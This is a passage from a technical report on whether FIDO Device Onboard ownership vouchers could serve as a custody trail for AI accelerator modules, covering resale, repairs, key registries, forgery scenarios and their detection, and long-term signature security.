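*go-fdo* rejects vouchers with no entries at onboarding by default, as rendezvous servers do at registration. To onboard its own module again, O must first extend the voucher, perhaps to another of its own keys, which adds an entry even though the module hasn't been sold.

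Companies may not keep the old voucher for long. In a draft on storing FDO credentials in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the FIDO Alliance (2023) advises them to destroy all available copies of a voucher once the device's credentials are replaced. This makes sense for onboarding, where an expired voucher has no further use and could reveal who supplied whom, but a custody trail would require companies to keep the old vouchers. *go-fdo* leaves the choice to whoever writes the storage software, which may delete the old voucher or mark it as replaced.

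### What still links two vouchers

The device key and its certificates stay the same, and the module includes the old hash of the certificates when it computes the new HMAC. An outsider who has the old and new vouchers can therefore compare their certificates to check whether they refer to the same device key. To prevent this, the FIDO Alliance suggests using FDO only once in a device's life, or only on closed networks where an attacker would learn nothing useful from a match.

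A rendezvous server could easily be that outsider. If O and a later buyer registered with the same server, its operator would receive both vouchers. The FIDO Alliance mentions in its privacy guidelines that a rendezvous service could track devices through a change of ownership.

Matching certificates don't show what happened between the two vouchers. The first voucher ends with key O1 and the second begins with key O2, and an outsider can't tell that both keys belong to O. Another company could have taken the module from O, reset it and started the second voucher, and the certificates would still match.

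The module's own signatures are better evidence that both vouchers belong to the same hardware. To prove its identity during onboarding, the module signs its current identifier together with a random number from the other side. If O and the next operator both kept these signed messages, they could show that the same device key had signed both the old identifier and the new one.

O could also make the connection itself by putting a hash of the old voucher in the extra-data field of the new voucher's first entry, which it signs with O2, and using O1 to sign a separate statement naming O2. Adding the hash would need no change to the standard, but the FIDO Alliance tells companies in its privacy guidelines not to use that field without a justification.

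The same guidelines would hinder regular checks on a running chip, since they forbid using FDO's keys for anything else once onboarding is complete. The TPM draft, however, lets a device use a general-purpose identity key as its FDO device key.

### Selling a used module

Suppose O runs the module for two years and then sells it to a second operator, P. The FIDO Alliance outlines the resale as follows:

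1. P sends O its public key, and O extends the replacement voucher to that key.
2. O returns the module to its factory state, erasing every secret except the FDO credentials from the last onboarding.
3. O turns FDO back on, switches the module off and ships it.
4. P registers with a rendezvous server and onboards the module, which again gets a new identifier and key hash.
5. P makes another zero-entry voucher.

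P receives a voucher with one entry, from O2 to P's key. It has the same structure as a factory voucher after a first sale, but the header field for the maker's key now contains O2. A reader who doesn't know M's real keys could mistake O for the maker.

A new voucher does not always mean a new operator, so a registry that counted every new voucher as a sale would overcount sales. If O wants to change the rendezvous instructions before the sale, it can onboard the module to itself, which produces another voucher. Some devices run FDO more than once during a single installation, for instance to update the firmware and then install the operating system.

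### Two operators and one repair

Suppose the module fails while P has it, and P sends it to a repair company, R. R fixes a fault that doesn't affect the device key, gives the module new FDO credentials and sends it back. P onboards it again. By then the module has had five vouchers:

| Voucher | Made by | Entries | What it shows by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M, at the factory | M to D, D to S, S to O | The keys that led from M to O |
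| 2 | O, when it onboards the module | O to P | O2 passed the module to P's key |
| 3 | P, when it onboards the module | None | No transfer |
| 4 | R, after the repair | R to P | R's key passed the module to P's key |
| 5 | P, when it onboards the module again | None | No transfer |

Someone who saw only voucher 4 would probably conclude that R had sold P a module. P could have recorded the trip to the repair shop by extending voucher 3 to R's key, but R doesn't need that entry to reset the module. Voucher 5, the only one that still works, contains no record of O, R or the original sellers. Its certificates may identify M if M's own certificate authority issued them.

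To join the five vouchers, an archive would need the final version of each, statements from O and P that connect their old and new keys, and a repair record from R that connects vouchers 3 and 4. The device's signed onboarding messages would help confirm that the files belong to the same module.

The vouchers are small: five of them, with five entries in total, take up about 7.2 kilobytes based on the sizes in the sample voucher. Collecting them is harder. M's copy of voucher 1 still stops at D. P handles vouchers 2 to 5, but FDO does not require O to give P voucher 1. If O and S both delete their copies of voucher 1, the surviving vouchers no longer show that S passed the module to O.

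### Switching FDO off, or keeping the old credentials

O can instead tell the module during onboarding to disable FDO permanently. The module can also end the cycle by not providing a replacement HMAC. The FIDO Alliance gives several reasons for limiting the number of transfers, including that each one may use up some write-once memory and that an attacker might use FDO to steal control of a device.

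Disabling FDO makes voucher 1 the last voucher, so there is no second chain to match with it. But O can still sell the module to P, who can set it up by other means, and FDO will record nothing. Disabling FDO also isn't necessarily permanent, because someone can load new credentials outside FDO, which creates a new voucher that begins with whoever loaded them.

With credential reuse, O onboards the module but leaves its identifier, key hash and HMAC unchanged. Voucher 1 remains valid, and if O later sells the module to P, O can add a fourth entry naming P's key. One file would then contain the whole route from M through D, S and O to P, which is the closest FDO comes to a lifelong custody trail.

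Leaving the credentials unchanged is also risky for P. O still has the version of the voucher that ends in O1, and the module would accept it even after P had onboarded the module. If the module ran FDO again and reached O's server first, O could take the module back. S and D could do the same with their shorter versions. Normal onboarding changes the credentials, so the module would reject all of these older versions.

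In Secure Device Onboard's *credential reuse protocol*, Intel advised against credential reuse in the normal supply chain for this reason and expected some high-security devices to refuse it. The FIDO Alliance intends credential reuse for demonstrations and testing, and for arrangements where a trusted supplier can restore a customer's system. Companies that buy expensive accelerators from sellers they don't fully trust would have good reason to refuse it too.

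### Returning a module

Returns can remove entries even before anyone has onboarded the module. If O rejects the module on delivery and wants a refund from S, O finds S's key in the voucher and extends the voucher "backwards" to it, adding a fourth entry from O to S. O then returns the module with the longer voucher.

According to the FIDO Alliance, S can make a usable voucher from this by truncating it, onboarding the module, or resetting the module. S could probably also extend it to the next buyer without doing any of these, since the ordinary rules don't seem to forbid the same key from appearing twice.

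| What S does | What S's voucher then contains | What is missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Extends it as it stands | All four entries and one for the next buyer | Nothing |
| Truncates it to the first appearance of S's key | M to D, D to S | O's time as holder, and the return |
| Onboards the module | No entries, with a new key of S's at the head | All earlier entries |
| Resets the module by factory procedures | No entries, with S's key at the head | All earlier entries, and possibly the old device certificate |

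Truncation is the hardest of these to notice. The shorter voucher still starts with M's key and passes every check, because the module has no record of how many entries the voucher used to have. Only a copy of the longer voucher, such as O's, would reveal the missing entries. A custody scheme could forbid truncation using little extra storage, since keeping both entries would add about 684 bytes, but to enforce the rule it would need such a copy from someone other than S.

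If O has already onboarded the module, O's current voucher starts with O2 and doesn't contain S's key. O can extend that voucher to S by adding an entry that names S, but S can't use it to recover the earlier entries from M to D and from D to S.

Backward extension also requires a valid voucher and the matching private key. If O has lost its key, or the voucher no longer matches the module's credential, the Alliance's remedy is a reset, which invalidates every outstanding voucher for the module, including copies held by other companies.

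A reset destroys less evidence if it preserves the device key. The TPM draft allows a company to keep that key and replace everything else, so the certificates still connect the old and new vouchers. It also allows a company to remove all the FDO data, and a new key and certificate would then break that connection. Honest refurbishers have good reasons to do either, but a dishonest seller could use the same procedures to hide where a module came from.

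### Repairs that replace the device key

The device key may be in a TPM or another security chip on the board, or inside the processor. If R replaces the part that holds it, the module gets a new device key and needs a new certificate. The old voucher then fails because the module can no longer produce a signature that matches the old certificate. If the HMAC secret was in the same part, the HMAC check fails too.

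R must therefore create new credentials and a new voucher. The new voucher may have the same description as the old one, but every module of that model shares that description. The records would show one module disappearing and another appearing at a repair shop, so an export authority couldn't distinguish the repair from a case in which someone smuggled the first module abroad and R obtained a second one elsewhere.

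R could fill the gap with a repair record that lists the old and new certificates and the serial numbers of the parts R kept. If the old key still works, R could also use it to sign the new certificate before removing the part. If the old part has failed, the authority has to rely on R's word and any physical evidence R kept. FDO provides no format for such a record.

A device can also change keys without losing any hardware. If the certificate authority has revoked the device certificate, the FIDO Alliance requires another device key for onboarding. The device may have a spare key, or a technician may load a new one, and the custody trail breaks at the same point in both cases.

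The opposite mistake can occur when R replaces the accelerator chip but keeps the part with the device key. The TPM draft lets a TPM's manufacturer load the FDO credentials before the TPM goes into any machine, in which case the voucher begins with that manufacturer and follows the TPM. If R moved the TPM to another board with suitable software, the voucher could still work, and the custody trail would continue unbroken while the original accelerator went elsewhere. The voucher's reliability as a record of the accelerator's custody therefore depends on which part of the AI server holds the identity.

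Some makers avoid a change of identity by keeping a second copy of the device key, which they can load into a replacement part after a hardware failure. The FIDO Alliance says this is becoming less common because most applications can now transfer trust to a new key instead. Restoring the old key would keep the certificate the same and the vouchers easy to match. But if the old part still worked, two pieces of hardware could authenticate with the same certificate, and the voucher couldn't show which was the original.

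## How could keys be tied to companies and places?

The voucher in the example ends at O's key. The FIDO Alliance calls voucher keys "just public keys", and matching them to companies would take a private data structure that the specification doesn't define. Anyone who wants a custody trail has to build that mapping and decide who may read it.

Even a correct mapping of keys to companies can point to a company that isn't the legal owner. An owner can subscribe to a cloud service that controls the owner key on its behalf, so someone who looked up that key might find the service provider instead of the owner.

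### Keys meant to be hard to trace

The option to change voucher keys goes back to Intel's earlier design, Secure Device Onboard, and makes the flow of devices harder to map. According to its documentation, companies can replace keys frequently so that nobody can use them to profile a maker, a device or an operator. Replacing keys protects trade secrets as well as networks, because a rival who collected vouchers signed with one long-lived key could count a distributor's shipments.

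Intel advertised Secure Device Onboard as a way to automate the tracking of device ownership in the supply chain. On *Secure Device ID*, a page about the EPID keys that the product could use, Intel also promised that nobody could trace a device to a particular owner. The two claims are compatible because a seller knows which customer supplied each key and can track its own stock, while an outsider who has only the vouchers sees unrelated keys.

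Changing keys therefore doesn't prevent tracing by someone who has the mapping. O could use a new key for every purchase and still be traceable if it reported each key to a registry. The conflict is over whether companies should have to disclose that information.

### Certificates in place of bare keys

If maker M chose certificates as the voucher's key encoding, a reader could take the company names from them and follow the sales without consulting a database.

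A certificate authority vouches for the name on each certificate. The seller also vouches for the buyer's name in a weaker sense, because the seller's signature covers the buyer's whole certificate chain. The FIDO Alliance reasons that someone who trusts the seller can trust the buyer's certificate. That may be enough for onboarding, but an export authority may be investigating the seller and so be unable to trust it. Someone checking the voucher can instead accept only certificates from authorities they already trust, but FDO provides no way for companies to agree on a list of those authorities.

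Without such a list, a smuggler could easily make a false registration by acting as its own certificate authority and issuing a certificate that names a respectable cloud provider but contains the smuggler's key. The voucher would still pass FDO's checks, which use the key but not the name.

When an honest company changes its key, it gets a new certificate in the same name, so a reader can connect the new key to the old one. Old entries are harder to check because entries have no dates. If the seller's certificate has expired or an authority has revoked it, a reader can't tell from the voucher whether the seller signed before or after that happened.

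### Claims in the extra-data field

The optional extra-data field in each entry can contain any number of items, each labeled with a type number. In its application note on the field, the FIDO Alliance reserves the numbers from −65,536 to 65,535 for its own use, but a custody scheme could use a number outside that range, such as −70,000, without asking anyone. The seller's signature covers the field. FDO doesn't encrypt the field, but companies may put encrypted data in it.

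In a 2023 document, the FIDO Alliance considered how a voucher could identify the client when an owner, such as a cloud provider, manages devices for several clients. A company in the supply chain writes a code for the client into the voucher, either in plain text or encrypted with a key that it shares with the owner. The client doesn't need its own key in the chain. The Alliance also considered giving each client a separate owner key, but found this less flexible.

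Only the signer vouches for what the field contains. *SSI4IoT* (Dayaratne, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a study of digital credentials for connected devices, ranks claims that a device or its owner makes about itself as the least trustworthy. A seller's claim about its buyer isn't much more trustworthy. S could falsely write that the buyer is a hospital in Norway, and the signature on that entry would still be genuine. If the buyer later changed its key, S could write the same name beside the new key, and a reader would again have only S's word that the key belonged to that buyer.

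The field must also fit in the device's memory, because the device receives every entry during onboarding. The FIDO Alliance recommends that the first entry include the maximum message size the device can process, and gives 512 and 65,535 bytes as examples. The standard entry in the sample voucher is 342 bytes, so a device with a 512-byte limit would have less than 170 bytes left for extra data.

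### A registry of vetted companies

A registry separate from the vouchers could list each public key with the company that used it and the dates of use. The vouchers would stay as they are, and the registry's operator would attest that the names are correct.

The operator could borrow much of the vetting from the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees these codes, has added a signed digital version, the verifiable LEI or vLEI. GLEIF approves the issuers, who then vet companies. GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out a procedure with roughly these steps:

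1. The issuer checks that its contact may sign for the company. The contact then names the company's representatives, preferably at least three.
2. The issuer verifies each representative's identity in a live session, such as a video call without filters or avatars.
3. The issuer sends a fresh challenge, and the representatives sign it with their private keys.
4. Two of the issuer's staff sign the credential, the representatives accept it, and GLEIF lists it on the company's public LEI page.

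This is far stronger than a seller's word, but the keys behind a vLEI don't fit neatly into a voucher. GLEIF's *Technical Requirements Part 1* (2026) gives two signature methods as examples, Ed25519 and ECDSA with the curve secp256k1, and FDO supports neither for vouchers. (It does support secp256r1, which is a different curve.) If a company has two or more representatives, at least two must sign its credential, but a voucher entry has room for only one signature.

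Using the vLEI to register FDO keys would be easier. O's representatives could sign a statement that a certain FDO key has belonged to O since a certain date. GLEIF already allows credentials with additional data to build on a company's vLEI. The registry should also make O sign a random number with the FDO key, since otherwise O could register a key it had copied from someone else's voucher.

If O changed its FDO key, its representatives would sign a new statement, and the registry would keep the old one because older vouchers would still contain the old key. O can also change the keys behind its vLEI without changing its identifier. It commits to the next set of keys in advance, so a thief who steals only the current keys can't replace them with their own. According to GLEIF, a company that also loses control of the next set may have to abandon its identifier and start again.

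A registry would also need to record which credentials were valid on the day of each sale. GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) lets the foundation revoke an issuer's authority, for example if it fails its annual review. Companies then have up to 90 days to find another issuer before their credentials stop verifying. An inspector who checked a three-year-old entry only against today's credentials might mistake an honest sale for a false one.

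The real director of a newly formed shell company could pass the video call, register a key without making a false statement, and send the chips elsewhere. GLEIF warns that a valid vLEI does not guarantee that a company is honest or complies with the law. An authority also cannot rely on LEI records to show who controls the company. GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report August 2026* (2026) counts 3,416,672 records, of which 1,195,418, or 35 per cent, had lapsed. It counts only 141,155 parent relationships, about one for every 24 records. Many companies have no parent to report, but investigators would probably have to look elsewhere for evidence of common ownership.

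Governments might also disagree about who should vet companies. Identity Week's *GLEIF confirms the Shanghai Electronic Certification Authority as China's latest Qualified vLEI* reports that GLEIF approved an issuer accredited by a Chinese ministry. An American export authority might not want to rely on that issuer for buyers in China, and Chinese buyers might refuse to use an American one. A custody scheme could accept only certain issuers, since GLEIF lets other systems add their own restrictions, but a short list would exclude some honest companies.

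### A sample entry for an accelerator

Suppose S sells the module to O on 14 October 2026, for use in O's data centre in Singapore. To add the details of the sale to entry 2, with O's agreement, the two companies could proceed as follows:

1. S sends O the proposed details, together with the hash of entry 1 and the hash of the module's identifier and description.
2. O adds its FDO public key, signs all of this with the matching private key, and returns the key and signature.
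3. S puts the details and O's countersignature into the extra-data field, and signs entry 2 as usual.

Secure Device Onboard already defined a message in which each buyer gives its public key to the seller, and that message could also carry the countersignature. O would then have to use its private key at the time of sale, which FDO otherwise avoids. O's hardware security module would also need a new signing label, because none of the six labels in version 2.0 covers accepting a sale.

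In the table, "proved" assumes that S and O have kept their private keys to themselves.

| Item | Sample value | Proved or attributed? | How to check it further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier history | Hash of entry 1 | Proved: S's key extended this version of the voucher | Verify the earlier entries |
| Next key | O's public key | Proved: S's key passed the module to this key | Look up the key in the registry |
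| Seller | S's LEI | Attributed to S and O | Match it to S's key in the registry |
| Buyer | O's LEI | Attributed to S and O | Match it to O's key in the registry |
| Date of sale | 14 October 2026 | Attributed to S and O | Compare invoices and shipping records |
| Declared site | O's data centre, Singapore | Attributed to S and O | Inspect the site |
| Export licence | EX-0001 (invented) | Attributed to S and O | Ask the authority that issued it |
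| Countersignature | O's signature | Proved: O's key approved the details | Verify it with O's public key |

The countersignature stops S from naming a company that never agreed to buy the module, and makes it hard for O to deny the details later. The details can still be false, because S and O can sign the same false date and site if both want to hide a diversion. O also signs before delivery, so the countersignature shows that O accepted the sale, not that it received the module.

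The scheme would have to define the date carefully. Secure Device Onboard's *Reseller Enablement Guide* tells resellers to extend vouchers when devices are "ordered or transferred", and for scarce accelerators these events could be months apart. A registry could record when it received the entry, which would show the latest the entry could have been signed but not when the module changed hands.

The site is probably the weakest item in the table, because O could move the module the next day without adding an entry. O could register a separate owner key for each data centre and extend the voucher whenever a module moved, but delegation is meant to avoid this work. The scheme could instead require O to file its delegate certificates, whose unique names could identify data centres. The authority would still have to rely on O's claim about where the hardware was.

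A statement from someone with less at stake, such as an inspector or the data centre's landlord, would help more. They could sign a record of the module's serial number, its location and the date. Dayaratne and colleagues likewise place more trust in a credential when several reputable parties independently endorse it. The scheme would also need a rule for updating the recorded site, because the FIDO Alliance doesn't specify whether extra data in a later entry replaces earlier data.

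The extra data in the sample would add roughly 220 bytes, including 96 for the countersignature. The entry would then be about 560 bytes, which is trivial for a server but too much for a device with the 512-byte limit.

### Who should be able to read it?

The companies have good reasons to keep such details private. If O learns that S bought the module from D, O may buy directly from D next time. A rival with enough entries could estimate M's sales or the size of O's next cluster, and a list of sites would help thieves. But export authorities could use these details, because a single sale rarely looks suspicious. They might want to know whether several buyers share an address, or whether a small company has bought more accelerators than its site can power.

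With full disclosure, S writes the details in plain text. Every later holder can check them before it pays, and an authority can read them from any copy of the voucher. But O also learns the terms of the earlier sales. The rendezvous server receives the whole voucher when O registers, so its operator learns them too. Disclosure still wouldn't be complete, because M's copy of the voucher ends at D.

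S could put a hash of the details into the entry instead, and reveal the details only when an authority asked for them. The authority would recompute the hash, and a match would show that S hadn't changed the details since signing. A plain hash wouldn't keep the details secret, because an outsider could identify the buyer by trying all 3.4 million LEIs with likely dates and sites until one combination matched. S could prevent this by hashing the details together with a long random number, and revealing the number only when it reveals the details. If S hashed each item separately, each with its own random number, it could show a customs officer the licence number without revealing the site.

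This hash takes up only 48 bytes, so the entry would fit within the 512-byte limit. But an authority can't search hashes for patterns, so it must already suspect a sale before it knows what to ask for. If S has closed down or refuses to cooperate, and O won't help either, the details stay hidden. S could encrypt the details with the authority's public key instead, but then companies in several countries would have to agree on which authority could read them.

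Disclosing to the maker alone would require the fewest new institutions. M already knows its own keys and may have the table that matches vouchers to serial numbers, so D and S could report each later sale to it. Distributors would dislike this, because M could use the information to take their customers. Foreign buyers might assume that M's government could demand the records, and so see little difference between disclosing to M and disclosing to that government. Also, no maker would see what a buyer had acquired from other makers.

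A combination would probably work best. The voucher would contain only the hash, and S would deposit the details and random numbers with a registry that authorities could search under agreed rules. Later buyers would learn nothing about earlier sales unless S chose to show them, and S could no longer obstruct an investigation by withholding the details. But the registry would be a target for theft, because its operator would hold a list of where many of the world's AI chips were supposed to be.

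## Can a voucher be forged?

A registry of names, dates and sites would be of little use if companies could fill it with false vouchers. The term "forged voucher" can mean four things, and the chance of detection depends on which one applies.

| Forgery | Who can detect it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or inserting an entry without the right private key | Anyone with the file | As soon as they check it |
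| Signing an entry with a stolen private key | The company that lost the key, from its own records | When it sees the false entry, which may be never |
| Using a genuine voucher for the wrong goods, or making one for a device that doesn't exist | Someone with access to the goods | When they power on the device and challenge it |
| Loading a device with new credentials and making a new voucher to match | Someone who knows the maker's keys or has the old voucher | When they check the new voucher against either |

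### Editing the file

Anyone can edit a voucher, but the edited version must still pass the offline checks. Suppose a forger obtains the voucher for the module that went from maker M through distributor D and server builder S to operator O.

| Change to the voucher | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Replace O's key in entry 2 with another key | S's signature on entry 2 |
| Insert a sale to a fictitious company between D and S | The signature on the new entry, which only D's private key could make |
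| Copy in an entry from another module's voucher | The hash of the identifier and description |
| Replace the device certificates | The certificate hash in the header |
| Replace the certificates and correct the header to match | The hash of the header in entry 0 |
| Correct entry 0 as well | M's signature on entry 0 |

*Formal Verification of the FDO Protocol* (Bussa, Sisto and Valenza, 2023) traces how far a forger can get by swapping the device certificate to pass off a rogue device as the real one. Each correction requires another, until the forger needs M's signature, which they can't produce. But they can replace M's key in the header with their own and sign entry 0 with it. If they also invent keys for D and S and put O's real public key at the end, the voucher passes every offline check.

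Bussa and colleagues consider the attack unrealistic because it works only if the owner doesn't know the maker's key. That is probably right for an operator that buys regularly from that maker. A customs officer who handles vouchers from many makers, each of which changes its keys over time, could more easily miss the substitution.

Deleting entries from the end of a voucher, as a seller may do after a return, also passes every check.

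### Trusting the maker's key

The module trusts M's key because the factory loaded a hash of it, but anyone else needs another reason to trust the key. The FIDO Alliance assumes that a rendezvous server can trust at least one key in the voucher, for example because the maker chose the server and gave it the key. A server that has no reason to trust any of the keys may still accept the voucher, as long as it limits the resources it uses on untrusted vouchers, because the module will do its own checks later. So a server's acceptance of a registration doesn't show that the voucher is genuine.

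A buyer normally relies on its seller. O has a contract with S, and S tells O that the first key in the voucher is M's. This is reasonable between trading partners, but it doesn't help an inspector who suspects S.

Relying on the device certificates instead isn't enough, even though M's certificate authority may be well known to the inspector. A forger can copy the certificates from a genuine voucher, put their hash in a new header under a different key, fill the HMAC field with random bytes and sign any sales they like. The certificates are real and the chain is consistent. The module would reject the voucher because neither the key hash nor the HMAC would match, but the inspector can't see this from the file.

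An inspector therefore needs to know M's voucher keys as well as its certificate authority. M could publish a signed list of those keys, with the dates it used each one, and keep old keys on the list for as long as anyone might need to check an old voucher. The inspector could then download the list and go on checking vouchers offline.

### Signing with a stolen key

A thief with a stolen private key can make valid signatures, so the offline checks won't catch a false entry. The number of devices at risk depends on whose key the thief has. Suppose M uses one key for 100,000 modules, D uses one key for the 20,000 it buys from M, and S uses one key for the 500 it buys from D.

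| Stolen key | Modules at risk | What the thief can sign |
|---|---|---|
| M's | 100,000 | A new first entry for any of them, and vouchers for modules that don't exist |
| D's | 20,000 | A new entry after M's for any module that M passed to D |
| S's | 500 | A new entry after D's for any module that D passed to S |

An operator's key can matter as much as a distributor's. If O orders all its accelerators under one owner key, someone who steals that key can sign delegate certificates that cover all of those accelerators.

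To take control of a real module, the thief also needs a copy of its voucher, because only the module's secret can produce the right HMAC. This is probably a weak barrier, because the older security guidance on the FIDO Device Onboard documentation site treats a maker's voucher database as commercially sensitive but not as a security secret. The theft must also happen before someone onboards the module with new credentials, since the old voucher stops working then.

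A thief who only wants to falsify the sales history has no such deadline. Entries have no dates, so the thief could sign one in 2029 and present it as a sale from 2026.

Under the same guidance, sellers should use each key only for a reasonable period or number of extensions. If D bought its 20,000 modules evenly over a year and changed its key every month, one stolen key would put about 1,700 modules at risk. D could also destroy each key after selling all the modules bought under it, so that nobody could steal the key later. But if a customer then returned a module and extended its voucher back to that key, D could not use the voucher.

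The guidance also recommends that companies log each use of a private key. If D found an entry signed with its key that wasn't in its log, D would know someone else had used the key. However, FDO doesn't send later versions of the voucher back to D, so D may never see the false entry. A registry could show D every entry signed with its keys.

If D were dishonest, it could also sign a sale to a smuggler, delete the log record and later claim that a thief had signed the sale with its key. An investigator couldn't tell from the voucher whether that was true. D's claim would be harder to believe if it kept its key in a hardware security module and an outside company kept the log.

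### A genuine voucher for the wrong goods

Suppose S sends 500 modules to an undisclosed buyer, fills O's boxes with older cards and gives O the 500 genuine vouchers. An auditor who examines only the files will find nothing wrong, because the signatures are valid, the first key is M's and the certificates are real. The HMACs are correct too, though the auditor can't check them.

O will discover the substitution when it switches the cards on, because the cards don't have the device keys that match the certificates. If O is part of the scheme, it can leave the boxes closed and show the auditor the vouchers. To detect the substitution, the auditor would have to power on a sample of the cards and challenge them.

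This would also expose most vouchers for devices that never existed. M, or someone with M's voucher key, can invent an identifier, fill in a random HMAC and sign the first entry. A company might do this to hide a shortage or make a shipment look larger. An auditor who has only the file can detect the fraud only by noticing a problem with the device certificates.

A successful challenge doesn't always prove that an accelerator is present. The FIDO Alliance allows FDO to run as an ordinary program with its keys stored in the file system. A laptop doing this could answer the challenge for an accelerator that doesn't exist, and it would also pass the HMAC check if it had created the secret. The auditor could prevent this only by requiring certificates from an authority that certifies only keys inside real accelerators. Someone who physically extracted a device key from a real accelerator could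 also make other hardware answer in its place.

Automatic onboarding makes substitution easier because a network will more readily accept a rogue device. The guidance on the FIDO Device Onboard site warns of this risk and recommends that companies in the supply chain look for opened boxes and broken seals.

### A device with new credentials

If an attacker replaces the FDO data in a real module, the HMAC in the old voucher no longer matches, even if the new data includes the same identifier and M's public key. The FIDO Alliance recommends that makers link the stored HMAC secret to the other stored credentials, so that changing any of them makes the secret invalid.

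O may not find out why onboarding failed. The error code for a failed HMAC also covers a bad signature, a wrong random number and several other faults, and the accompanying text must leave out sensitive security details. An inspector would need to investigate further before treating the failure as evidence of tampering.

A more serious limitation is that the module checks the HMAC itself. If an attacker has replaced the module's FDO software and can still use its device key, the new software can skip the check and continue as normal. The Alliance claims only that the check "increases confidence" that nobody has reinitialised the device. How much confidence the check deserves depends on how well the module protects its FDO software.

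The attacker can also create a new voucher to match the new credentials. It will be internally consistent, and the module will accept it. Honest refurbishers do the same thing, so the voucher is a forgery only if someone presents it as the original. A reader who knows M's keys will see that the voucher starts with a different key. If the attacker has also stolen M's key, this check won't detect the forgery, and the reader will need the original voucher for comparison. Matching device certificates in the two vouchers would then show that the same device had two factory histories, unless the attacker had also replaced the device key.

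### What can companies revoke?

A certificate authority can revoke a device certificate, for example after learning that someone has extracted the key. The FIDO Alliance recommends that owners and rendezvous servers check for revocation, either by asking the authority online or by downloading its list of revoked certificates. Owners should check delegate certificates in the same way.

FDO has no standard way to check whether a seller has withdrawn an individual voucher entry. The FIDO Alliance's steps for verifying a voucher cover signatures, hashes, keys and certificates, but not withdrawals. An entry also has no standard field for the location of a withdrawal notice.

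If S signs a module over to the wrong key, it can ask whoever holds that key to extend the voucher back, but they have to cooperate. It can also have the module reset, but only by someone who has the module. Revoking the device certificate would stop the wrong party from onboarding the module with an owner that checks certificates, but it would stop the rightful buyer from doing so too.

If the voucher contains company certificates, an authority can revoke S's certificate after a theft. Revocation doesn't cancel S's entries, and because the entries are undated, it doesn't show which ones S signed before the theft.

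Version 2.0 adds an option, Name-Owner Match, in which a certificate identifies an owner by name instead of by one fixed key. The Alliance offers it for cases where outside certificate authorities revoke and reissue certificates. It might let a company replace a stolen key without asking its suppliers to extend every voucher again. But the authority would still revoke the company's certificate rather than an individual sale.

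The theft of M's key would be the hardest to repair. M could start using a new key for future production, but every module already in a box would still contain the hash of the old one. Someone would have to power on each module and replace its credentials.

A registry could keep a list of disputed voucher entries, each identified by its hash. Buyers and inspectors could check the list before relying on a voucher. Modules wouldn't check it, so a thief could still take control of one, but anyone who looked at the list would see that the false sale was disputed.

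### What have security researchers found?

Bussa and colleagues carried out what was, to their knowledge, the first formal verification of FDO. They wrote a mathematical model of the protocol and used the program ProVerif to search it for attacks. The attacker in the model can read, change and replay any message outside the factory but can't break the cryptography. They tested whether the device and owner could reliably authenticate each other, and whether the encryption key the two agreed on stayed secret.

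ProVerif proved these properties against an outsider and against an attacker who owned another genuine device from the same maker, but couldn't prove them against a dishonest reseller. The reseller can keep the version of the voucher that ends in its own key, sell the device, and later use that version to pose as the owner. It can also overwrite the real owner's address on the rendezvous server with its own, so the device can't find its buyer. The researchers suggest that servers reject a shorter version of a voucher they have already received, but this doesn't help if the reseller registers first.

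For custody, then, the proofs hold only if the resellers are honest, and resellers are among the companies an export authority would most want to check. The study modelled vouchers with at most three entries, one of them for the maker's own key, and didn't test the attack on a real device. It also predates version 2.0, with its new order of proof and delegation, but the reseller's attack should still work there because the device still has no record of how many sales took place.

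A proof about the design also does little to rule out mistakes in the software. A master's thesis at Paderborn University, *Security Analysis of FIDO Device Onboading Protocol*, tested Intel's reference implementation and DEVITY's product KEYNOA. It concentrated on the formats that FDO uses to encode and sign data, and on incorrect configuration. It found security gaps in the implementations and proposed fixes. A registry that accepted vouchers from strangers would face similar risks, since its software would have to read files that an attacker might have designed to exploit such flaws.

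The FIDO Alliance published an assessment in 2022 listing the security requirements that FDO must meet to achieve its goals. Independent work matters more here because the Alliance was judging its own design.

*ASOP*, which proposes a rival onboarding protocol, criticizes FDO's security on three main points. One is that a seller may refuse to transfer a voucher or may sign it over to the wrong key. A buyer can easily detect a wrong key by comparing the voucher's key with its own before paying, but cryptography can't force a seller to sign.

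Another criticism is that the rendezvous server is open to the same attacks as the internet's domain name system, including attempts to overload it or to track devices. FDO's best defence is that the device still checks whoever answers at the address it receives. This addresses the risk of a takeover by an outsider, but an attacker can still cause delays, as Bussa and colleagues confirm.

The third criticism is that the elliptic curves P-256 and P-384 are weak. *ASOP* cites work by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, whose objections are mainly about how the designers chose the curves' constants and how easily programmers can make mistakes when implementing the curves. These objections don't provide a way to forge signatures when the software is correct. Makers can also choose RSA, an older signature system, for the voucher, although FDO's basic profile still uses these curves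 for the device's own signature.

*ASOP* leaves its security analysis to future work, so it offers no evidence yet that it is safer. It is also a poor substitute for a custody trail because it creates no record of earlier sales, has a user connect the device with a smartphone, and explicitly excludes large industrial deployments.

### Signatures that must last for years

Vouchers use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge by working out the private key from the public key. Version 2.0 doesn't yet include post-quantum signatures, which such a computer couldn't forge. The FIDO Alliance strongly urges developers to prepare for post-quantum methods but doesn't require them. It expects to add them soon, perhaps without a full new release, and in the meantime encourages larger keys where the hardware supports them.

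Forgery is a manageable risk for onboarding, because a voucher's signatures need to stay secure only until the buyer takes control, which may be a few months after manufacture. But an export authority might want to rely on the same voucher 15 years later. By then, someone with a quantum computer might be able to recover the private keys of M, D and S from the public keys in the file. They could then write a different sales history that passed every check, and nothing in the entries would show that it was written later. Genuine records would lose value too, because any company could claim that its signature was forged.

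A registry could reduce this risk without waiting for changes to FDO. It could record a hash of each voucher on the day it arrived and sign that record with a post-quantum method. Hashes are much less vulnerable to quantum computers, so a history forged later wouldn't match the hash on file. This would protect only vouchers that companies had filed before quantum computers could forge them.

Switching the signatures inside the voucher to post-quantum ones is harder. Since all the voucher's keys must be of one type, a distributor can't just add a post-quantum entry to an older voucher. A module built to check only elliptic-curve signatures would need new software and credentials first, so makers would have to plan for the change before the modules left the factory.

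## What happens if a device is sold twice?

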